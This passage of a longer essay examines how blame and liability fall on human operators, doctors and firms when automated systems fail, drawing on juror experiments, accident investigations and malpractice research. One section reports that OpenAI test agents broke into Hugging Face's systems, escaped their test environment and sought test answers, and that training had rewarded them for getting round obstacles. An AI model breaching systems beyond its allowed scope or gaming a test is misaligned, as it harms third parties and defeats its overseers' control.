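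Whether a human could have intervened therefore explains most of the conflict in the findings. People blame a machine at least as much as a human when the machine alone makes the mistake, but less when a human had a chance to correct it. Beckers and colleagues cite other studies in which participants shifted blame towards the car or its maker if the car had no steering wheel, pedals or override button. Blame seems to depend on whether the person had the controls, not on whether they could realistically have used them in time.

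This could weaken deterrence for manufacturers. Nobody has measured whether damages follow these ratings, but if they fell in proportion, the maker of a car with a human on standby would pay about 79% of what the maker of a fully autonomous car would pay. The maker of a car with the system on standby would pay about 64%. The rich firm from the earlier example, which could cause $1,000,000 of harm and always gets caught, would still choose the highest level of care at 79%. At 64% it would choose the middle level, and the chance of harm would rise from 1% to 4%. Awad and colleagues conclude that jury decisions might fail to regulate cars with shared control properly, and that federal safety rules may be necessary.

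### Doctors who overrule an AI

A radiologist usually has time to look at a scan and can disagree with the AI, while a driver who takes over from a car may have only seconds to react. In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 adults to judge malpractice suits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that, in the case of a patient with bleeding in the brain, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

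The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but it looked worse when the AI had found the bleed, perhaps because this suggested the bleed was easy to see. Some participants learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of the scans it clears that do contain an abnormality. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information reduced support for the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein thinks people often assume AI is perfect and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it isn't.

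The same team then varied how many times the radiologist looked at the scan. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about an AI that correctly flagged a scan and a radiologist who wrongly saw no bleed. In one version, the radiologist looked once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist looked before seeing it and again afterwards. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist looked once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist looked twice. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the earlier result with no AI.

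The experiment doesn't show whether participants gave credit for the second look or for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. A simple explanation is that two readings look like more work. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* mentions that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, which is an odder explanation because the radiologist had just overruled the machine.

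Doctors also get some protection from an AI that agrees with them about treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, told American adults about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The doctor had chosen either the standard dose or an unusual one, and an AI had recommended either the same dose or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves, so the researchers included 248 German physicians. Higher numbers mean a more reasonable decision:

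| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, the AI's agreement raised the American ratings by 1.22 points for either dose. By 2023, it raised them by only 0.42. The original pattern has lasted, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the effect was only about a third as large. The samples and wording were not identical, so changing attitudes may not explain the whole drop. In Germany, the AI's agreement clearly affected physicians' ratings only for the unusual dose, and other adults' ratings only for the standard one.

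If the AI recommends the standard dose, a doctor who fears a lawsuit has good reason to follow it, because rejecting it means giving an unusual dose against the AI's advice, which has the lowest rating in every row. If the AI recommends an unusual dose, the doctor must depart from either the AI's advice or standard care, and the ratings for these two choices are fairly close. These experiments give little support to legal scholars' earlier worry that malpractice law would stop doctors from following unusual but beneficial AI advice.

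### How staff might protect themselves

The experiments measured what mock jurors thought of a doctor, not what doctors do, so it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that fear of blame makes doctors defer to AI. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because a mistaken disagreement will count against them. Patients then get unnecessary follow-up tests, and everyone pays for them.

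To estimate how large the effect might be, suppose a radiologist without AI clears a scan if the chance of a bleed is below 1%, the point at which the risk of losing a lawsuit balances the trouble of ordering another test. If the radiologist misses a bleed and is sued, an AI flag raises the chance of losing from 56% to 75%. If nothing else changes, the radiologist should now clear the scan only if the chance of a bleed is below about 0.75%. The flag is also evidence of a bleed, which is a good medical reason for caution, but the lower threshold comes only from fear of blame. It might still help patients if the AI is good and further tests are cheap.

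Reading the scan twice would bring the threshold back to about 1%, so a radiologist who can show diligence faces less legal risk when disagreeing with the AI. The second reading takes time, but Bernstein and colleagues expect it to make diagnoses more accurate too. That is plausible if the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. If the first reading becomes a formality done only to persuade a jury, it will protect the radiologist without helping the patient. It is also unknown whether reading twice reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

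*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also reports that some institutions keep permanent records of what the AI found. If a radiologist overrules the AI and the AI was right, the patient's lawyer can use the record as proof. Better traceability could therefore make radiologists more reluctant to disagree with the AI, even when it is wrong.

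There is some evidence from outside medicine that people use AI to protect themselves. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Many did not consider the tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. This evidence is closer to the predicted behaviour than a mock verdict is, but it is still self-reported.

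### When an operator deserves the blame

Mock jurors punished a radiologist for overruling an AI that was right. Critics of human oversight usually complain about automation bias, in which people follow an AI that is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues call this bias weak when the operator follows the machine without looking at accessible evidence that contradicts it, and strong when the operator has seen the evidence and follows the machine anyway.

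On one view, weak automation bias in high-stakes work is culpable negligence, because the operator ought to have looked. This applies only if a person with the right expertise could have recognised the evidence with reasonable effort. If the workload or the design of the system makes checking impractical, the operator isn't guilty of automation bias at all. A clerk who has to approve several hundred AI actions an hour would have this excuse.

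The fault in strong automation bias is excessive deference. In one example from Jovchevski and colleagues, a loan officer thinks a small-business applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but an AI rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows the AI's data included too few people with this kind of income but rejects the application because the AI has usually been right. Jovchevski and colleagues think this kind of deference compromises the officer's autonomy and the duty to exercise human judgement.

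One objection is that deferring to a machine can be sensible if you aren't confident in your own opinion. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that it depends on whether the machine deserves that much trust, not on how confident the operator feels. This reply works for the loan officer, who had a specific reason to doubt the AI in this case. It works less well for an experiment they cite, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts gave up their own answer for a conflicting one from an AI. This made 38 estimates worse and 29 better. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias. But an expert who changes an answer can't yet know whether the new one is better, so it seems wrong to blame only those whose answers got worse. It would be fairer to judge each expert by what they knew about the AI's weaknesses.

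By these standards, the judge in Avery's bail story could have shown either kind of bias or neither. A judge who never opened the file was negligent. One who read it, thought $5,000 was right and set $40,000 anyway deferred too much to the AI. One with two minutes per case may have had no chance to do better, in which case the blame belongs with whoever set the schedule. Avery's participants didn't know which of these had happened. A real investigation could find out, but only if it had records of what the judge looked at and how much time the judge had, as well as what the AI recommended.

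The distinction also matters for prevention. The threat of blame may persuade a negligent reviewer to open the file, but it could make a deferential reviewer defer even more if agreeing with the machine is safer in court.

### From written stories to real juries

We can't infer from these experiments how much a detail such as an AI's involvement would change a real verdict. Real jurors hear witnesses for both sides, and Tobia and colleagues note that one expert would normally defend following the AI while another would criticise it. Jurors also deliberate. Avery thinks this might make a group more extreme and therefore harder on the human, but acknowledges that research on deliberation is inconsistent. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, although lawyers negotiate those settlements with a likely verdict in mind.

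The stories also leave out how often harm occurs. Every patient in the chemotherapy experiments suffers, so participants judged the doctor only after a bad outcome. A doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong may still face less legal risk by overruling it, because a patient who recovers has no reason to sue. Experience could also change people's opinions. Of the 250 people Beckers and colleagues recruited, 201 had never or only rarely driven a partially automated car.

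Most importantly, someone other than the person blamed may have to pay. A hospital that has to pay for its radiologist's negligence has a reason to schedule time for a second reading, even if the jury thinks the radiologist was entirely at fault. A private motorist does not work for the carmaker, so a jury that puts all the fault on the motorist gives the carmaker no such reason to make handoffs safer.

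## Accidents in which operators took the blame, and cases in which firms did

After a real accident, investigators can spend months finding out what the operator knew and what the machine was doing, and they learn far more than any mock juror does. The public may have decided whom to blame long before the investigation ends.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that an operator can end up taking the blame for a failure they could hardly control, even if no one intends it. She calls such an operator a moral crumple zone, and thinks the problem comes from how people build and regulate automated systems. The machine does nearly all the work while a human remains formally in charge, so the human seems responsible for whatever the machine can't handle.

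If Elish is right, blame may frighten operators who could have done little and spare the managers and engineers who could have done more. But newspapers can blame one party while the legal or financial consequences fall on another.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania tried to clear a clogged pipe and accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure but jammed open, so cooling water drained out. Pumps started automatically to replace the lost water, but the operators thought there was too much water in the system and shut the pumps off. More than a third of the reactor's core melted, although the accident directly caused no deaths.

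Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish explains that the operators made bad decisions because they had bad information. No instrument directly showed how much cooling water was left, so they had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. A control-room light also appeared to show that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The clogging had caused trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

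Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open and they cut off the replacement water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island in time.

The president's commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", and explained that it meant failures by the organisations that built, ran and regulated nuclear plants as well as by individuals. Elish quotes the statement and takes it as blame for the operators, which is narrower than what the commission meant.

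Blaming the operators did not prevent redesign. Regulators required plants to show the actual position of their relief valves and to review the layout of their control rooms. Operators got more simulator training, as well as new procedures for responding to symptoms without first diagnosing the cause.

It also did not protect the plant's owners from the cost. They lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion. In Shavell's model, the prospect of such a loss should have made them very careful. But a firm guards only against dangers it takes seriously, and these managers had treated the clogged pipe as a nuisance.

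### Air France 447

In 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected because their readings had become unreliable. The aircraft also switched from "normal law", a mode in which its computers override any move that would cause a stall, to "alternate law", which lacks this protection. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled.

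Lowering the nose to recover from a stall is basic knowledge for pilots, and this crew had over four minutes between the sensors' failure and the crash. But the aircraft made recovery harder. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped warning of a stall. Lowering the nose, which was the correct response, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. The two pilots' control sticks also didn't move together. At one point, one pilot was pushing forward while the other was pulling back, and neither knew what the other was doing.

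In their final report, published in 2012, the French investigators found that the frozen sensors had begun the chain of events and that the crew's responses had led to the crash. They also pointed to the crew's training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. According to Elish, American news outlets emphasised the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

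Elish's best argument here is about aviation rules more than press coverage. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and this has not changed for decades, although the autopilot now does most of the flying. Under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When the handover itself is the problem, no certified part has malfunctioned, so only the pilot is left to blame. This could happen after any accident of this type, regardless of how the press covered it.

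Blaming the pilots probably could not have prevented another crash, because they were dead and other pilots already risk their own lives when they fly. Better equipment and training could help, and regulators acted on both. Within three months, European regulators ordered airlines to replace this type of sensor. They were able to act nearly two years before search teams recovered the flight recorders because the plane had automatically radioed maintenance messages that pointed to the airspeed readings. Regulators and airlines later added training in flying by hand at high altitude and recovering from stalls. However, Airbus kept control sticks that do not move together. Air France and Airbus also stood trial in France for involuntary manslaughter, so the law did not treat the crash as the pilots' fault alone.

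None of this is an argument against autopilots. Elish acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

One night in March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car recorded what its software did and a camera filmed the driver, so investigators could establish what both were doing in the last few seconds before the crash.

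According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report in 2019, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it predicted her path less accurately. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed its response for a second because Uber had programmed it to do so to prevent braking at false alarms.

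Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash and found that its system would have avoided a collision in 17 of them.

The driver had been looking at a phone for about a third of the trip and looked up roughly a second before the impact. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. It named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes, and traced them all to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight.

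Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars the previous autumn and had no dedicated safety manager. Its managers could review recordings of their drivers but rarely did. The recordings helped investigators reconstruct the crash, but they would have been more useful if someone had watched a sample earlier. Uber could then have dealt with drivers who used their phones, and drivers might have behaved better if they had expected anyone to look.

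The consequences were shared much less evenly than the causes. Elish notes that Tempe's police chief told a reporter within days that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver could face charges. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020, prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty in 2023 to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family.

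This fits Elish's concept only partly. Someone who looks at a phone while supervising a test car has far more control over the outcome than the operators at Three Mile Island did, and some blame seems fair. But Uber gave one person a monotonous job that people are known to do badly, and removed the colleague and the braking system that might have compensated for a lapse. Uber also had alternatives, since Google had already decided against cars that depend on a human in the most difficult moments because it did not think it could reasonably solve the handoff problem.

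Uber changed a great deal even though nobody prosecuted it. It stopped testing at once and closed its Arizona operation. When it resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh nine months later, it put two employees in each car, monitored them more closely and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division. It is unclear how much of this was due to fear of liability and how much to bad publicity, Arizona's suspension of its testing or alarm among its engineers. Uber could easily have added a second employee and left the emergency braking on before the crash, which suggests that it had not expected the consequences it later faced.

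### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving in Florida using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, when he bent down to pick up his phone. His car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee's mistake was at least as obvious as the Uber driver's. Yet in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla, according to a Chinese news report by 快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). Tesla had to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

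The car's data mattered at the trial. The victims' lawyers had asked Tesla for the data recorded around the time of the crash, and Tesla had said it could not find it. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that an outside expert then recovered the data from the car's own computer, and that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes of the crash. Tesla denied hiding the data deliberately. Either way, Tesla held records that could be used against it, and the plaintiffs needed an expert with rare technical skill to get them. Most victims' lawyers would not have found one, which is one way a firm that controls its own logs can have a low chance of paying for harm.

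The punitive damages make a large difference to deterrence. If $43 million was 33% of the compensation, the jury valued the whole loss at about $130 million. If Tesla had paid only its share, it would have borne a third of the loss, which can be too little to make a precaution worthwhile, as in the example of the three firms. The full award is nearly 1.9 times the loss, which would be about right for deterrence if the company ended up paying for slightly more than half of such crashes.

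The award may shrink. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia urged the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. That limit would leave Tesla owing about $172 million, still around 1.3 times the loss. A Florida senator also introduced a bill to restrict the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems, but it died in committee in March. Real firms can therefore hope that a change in the law will reduce their expected costs, while the firm in Shavell's model can reduce them only by taking care or avoiding detection.

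The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and the case was before the appeals court in July. Tesla has since settled other cases faster, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解* (2026). One concerned a driver who died in California in 2023 when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire engine parked across the road. The judge in that case had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. Tesla avoided a jury by settling on confidential terms.

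A secret settlement can still deter a company, because it has to pay. But when Tesla settles secretly, it does not have to explain itself in open court, and other manufacturers learn less about which design choices were dangerous. The verdict led Tesla to settle lawsuits faster, but that isn't evidence that it made the cars safer.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

No person was directing OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, so there was no obvious operator to blame.

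Some reports blamed the model instead, saying it "went rogue". DeBardeleben thinks this misplaces accountability, because the agents were still pursuing the goal OpenAI gave them. If the problem is a rogue model, the remedy is a better-behaved one, but DeBardeleben would also ask how a system that was supposed to be taking a test could gain control of computers outside the test.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) describes what Hugging Face learned from the records. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions it reconstructed had failed, and the agents were looking for answers to the test and seemed not to be trying to cause damage. The records also let Hugging Face tell users, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that there was no evidence of tampering with the public models on its platform.

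They did not prevent the intrusion, which lasted from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI reportedly did not realise that its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI had received earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, an internal team had noticed agents getting access to the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, 12 days before the intrusion began, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. The people on call investigated and decided that the test did not need to stop.

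Better logging would have made little difference to that decision, because the tool had worked and people had looked at what it found. OpenAI later wrote that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI also found that training might have encouraged the behaviour, since models had sometimes been rewarded after getting round obstacles in unintended ways.

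Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and much of its cyber-related research had to wait until it could meet a stricter security standard. OpenAI also isolated its test systems more tightly and began continuous security testing, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports. Other developers seem to have learned from the incident too. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests.

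MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to keep its records of the incident. OpenAI described its new safeguards two weeks later. Fear of legal action may have contributed to them, but the company had plenty of other reasons to act after losing control of its own agents.

California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. An order to change practices would work more like regulation than like damages, because it would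 require precautions before the next accident.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This resembles the excuse that bugs are inevitable, which Nissenbaum listed among the barriers to accountability. The defence would be stronger if OpenAI had received no warning. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). After May and June, OpenAI could have foreseen that its agents might escape somehow, though not the particular vulnerability they exploited.

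The court will have to rely partly on records that OpenAI made and analysed. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has called for independent investigations of such incidents. These would examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. OpenAI did bring in METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. This was much more scrutiny than Uber's test drivers received before the Tempe crash, but it took place after the incident and at OpenAI's invitation.

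### Workers who defend an AI's decisions

Far more people answer for AI systems in routine work than in disasters. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who had regularly used such systems for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in jobs where software scheduled work, allocated resources or recommended decisions. The interviews lasted about an hour and a half each and took place at the workers' workplaces, where they demonstrated how they used the system.

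The doctors still made the final decisions and expected to answer for them, whereas the bank staff had to answer for decisions made by software. The software approved or rejected loan applications, and the staff told the customers. One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer described two friends who had applied in very similar circumstances. The system approved one and rejected the other, and the loan officer could only apologise and admit to not knowing why.

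Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". The worker is accountable for decisions that the AI has the authority to make. This is close to the reverse of DeBardeleben's complaint that an AI agent acts without facing consequences, though both can be true of the same loan. Some bank staff knew that applicants had gone bankrupt after a medical emergency or natural disaster and thought the system had judged them too harshly, but the staff had few ways to record this or change the result. The last link in the five-link chain is missing here, because pressure from an angry customer could not improve the banker's decision when the AI was making it.

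Workers whose software recommended or assigned tasks had slightly more freedom, but it was hard to use. A recruiting director said that after the AI has made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The bank rule that makes staff justify only their disagreements with an AI creates the same pressure, but here no one had written such a rule. Supervision did not reliably make workers comply. A crew member at a chain said that staff followed the scheduling system for a while after someone came to check on them, then went back to doing what they liked.

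Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. Lee and colleagues chose the three fields for their contrasts, and nearly all the workers in a field had the same relationship to their software, so the study can't separate the effect of that relationship from the effect of working in a bank or a hospital. They also interviewed only workers. A bank manager might have said that the software makes fewer mistakes than the staff used to.

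However, *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) summarises a longer field study with similar findings, by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić, in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. Workers there also had to defend AI decisions they had not made. If they could not keep learning from the people they explained those decisions to, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept whatever the AI had decided.

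### How common are moral crumple zones?

Elish chose Three Mile Island and Air France 447 because the operators took the blame, so these cases can show how a moral crumple zone forms but not how often one does. Elish does not claim otherwise, and offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample. This radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. The technicians had entered the commands that triggered the fault, but the press blamed the computer and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer.

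Elish suggests several reasons for the difference. The Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer, so there was no rush to blame a technician. The technicians also couldn't tell that anything was wrong unless patients complained of pain. And the software clearly did something it wasn't supposed to do, whereas the autopilot on Flight 447 disconnected as designed.

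The Hugging Face incident became public within days, but California sued the company, not the employees who let the test continue. Rapid publicity therefore isn't enough to create a moral crumple zone. Whether a person was visibly in charge at the moment of failure probably matters more, which is also what the experiments on shared control of cars found.

Sometimes the operator is to blame. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. An accident is therefore not a moral crumple zone just because the driver was blamed.

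Benavides is no more representative than Elish's cases. It is famous because it was unusual for a jury to hold Tesla responsible. Two California juries had found in the company's favour in 2023. To measure how often operators or firms take the blame, researchers would need a full list of accidents of one kind, such as all reported crashes with a driver-assistance system switched on. Without knowing the legal outcomes, they would judge from the technical records how much control each person had, and then check who paid or went to court. Crash-reporting rules could provide the list, but confidential settlements would hide many of the payments.

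A company could protect itself from some of the blame for an accident by hiring someone to approve an agent's actions, whether or not that person has time to catch the agent's mistakes. A court that wanted to discourage this would have to ask how many actions the person had to approve in an hour and whether anyone had ever stopped the agent.

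## What happened to patient safety when malpractice liability changed

Since the 1970s, many American states have changed the law on suing doctors, and researchers have used patients' records to check whether care got better or worse. Medicine is the best-studied test of deterrence because a malpractice suit usually accuses a particular doctor, which makes it fairly clear whose behaviour the threat should affect. Hospitals also keep detailed records of complications and deaths, whether or not anyone sues. And because states changed their laws in different years, researchers can compare a state that changed its law with states that didn't.

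Road accidents offer a similar test, but the results conflict. Some governments replaced lawsuits between drivers with no-fault insurance, which reduces what careless drivers pay for the harm they cause. In a 2015 piece for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars review recent work, Nora Freeman Engstrom notes that some researchers found a marked rise in road deaths in New Zealand and Quebec, while others found no effect in US states.

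The best-known change to malpractice law is a cap on noneconomic damages, which compensate patients for pain and suffering rather than lost wages or medical bills. These damages make up over half of a typical award, and nearly thirty states cap them (Frakes and Jena, 2014, *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*). California set its cap at $250,000 and didn't adjust it for inflation. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) calculated that the cap would have needed to be $1.257 million by the end of 2021 to keep its original value.

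Researchers usually estimate a cap's effect by comparing changes over time in states that adopt one and states that don't. Suppose complications rise from 20 to 23 per thousand patients in a state that adopts a cap, and from 20 to 21 in the other states. The rise of one in the other states probably had another cause, so researchers attribute only two of the three additional complications per thousand to the cap. This works only if complications would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states without the cap.

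### How much doctors have to fear

Under the deterrence formula, malpractice liability should make little difference to patient safety. Engstrom reports that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue and that one in six valid claims receives nothing, so a negligent injury leads to a payment less than 2% of the time. The rich firm in the earlier example would spend nothing on care at those odds. Doctors have even less at stake financially because their insurers pay and carelessness doesn't usually raise their premiums.

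But insurance doesn't cover the stress of a lawsuit, the time it takes or the damage to a doctor's reputation. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) cites data showing that 31% of American doctors have been sued, although over 70% of the suits ended without a payment. So doctors have good reason to expect a lawsuit during their careers, even though any one mistake is unlikely to cause one.

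Malpractice liability can be a poor incentive. Sage and Underhill point out in their editorial *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* that liability won't improve doctors' behaviour unless they believe that good care prevents lawsuits. Many patients with good claims never sue, while some with bad claims do. Doctors also tend to learn about liability from rumours and anecdotes, and a doctor who hasn't heard that the state capped damages has no reason to become less careful.

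Still, caps seem to reduce the threat. Courtemanche and Garuccio collected 13 findings about caps or malpractice reform in general from studies designed to identify cause and effect. Ten showed a reduction in malpractice risk, which includes claims, premiums and doctors' own assessments, and none showed an increase.

### Thirty-seven studies of liability and care

Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies published since 1990. These studies measured liability risk in many ways, including changes in state law, insurance premiums, the number of paid claims and the size of payments. The results were:

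| Outcome | Studies | No link with liability risk | Some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth, including birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, including safety indicators and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The rows add up to more than 37 because some studies covered several outcomes. Any evidence of a link was usually limited or appeared only in some analyses. Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, "at least in its current form", was not associated with better care.

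A count like this doesn't show whether the threat of liability has no effect or the studies had too little data to detect one. Serious medical errors are rare, so the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research argues that researchers may need to combine patients and outcomes to detect deterrence. Mello and colleagues couldn't combine the 37 studies into one estimate because their designs differed too much.

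Sage and Underhill think the review answers its question convincingly, but they suspect that grouping such different measures of liability may have biased it towards finding no effect. Some of the studies looked at subtle changes in state law that doctors may never have noticed. If doctors didn't notice a change, its lack of effect is weak evidence of how they would respond to a threat they did notice.

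Cause and effect are also hard to separate. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of liability risk included the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance, all of which can rise because doctors are careless. Suppose a county has unusually careless surgeons, and the resulting lawsuits make them somewhat more careful. Its patients may still fare worse than patients in a county with few lawsuits, so comparing the two counties would miss the improvement. Studies of changes in the law are less prone to this error.

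### Soldiers who cannot sue

Most legal changes make lawsuits less frequent or less expensive, but active-duty members of the U.S. armed forces who are treated by military doctors on a base cannot sue the doctors or the government for malpractice. They can sue over care at a civilian hospital under contract with the military. Their families and retired personnel can sue in either place.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to estimate the effects of liability. They compared active-duty patients treated on and off base, and made the same comparison for patients who could sue in either setting to account for other differences between military and civilian hospitals. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients into civilian care, where they could sue. The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, according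 to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of an earlier version of the paper.

Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital inpatients by about 5%. Patients who could not sue also had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients' health, on measures including deaths and readmissions. This suggests that much of the extra testing of patients who could sue was defensive medicine, care that doctors choose mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

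Frakes and Gruber call their evidence only "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried, so they may respond differently to the threat of lawsuits. Active-duty patients are healthier than the general population, and because few of them die in hospital, a modest increase in deaths would be hard to detect. Base hospitals also treat patients who can sue. If doctors there follow the same habits with everyone, the comparison will underestimate the effect of liability.

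Defensive medicine can also mean doing less. In a later study of childbirth in the same military system, Gruber and Frakes found that doctors immune from lawsuits performed about 4% more caesarean sections. Gruber explained in MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* that doctors who worry about being blamed for their actions may treat patients less. Liability therefore seems to encourage tests, which are easy to defend, while discouraging some operations because they can go visibly wrong. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the childbirth study found no evidence that immunity affected the health outcomes it measured.

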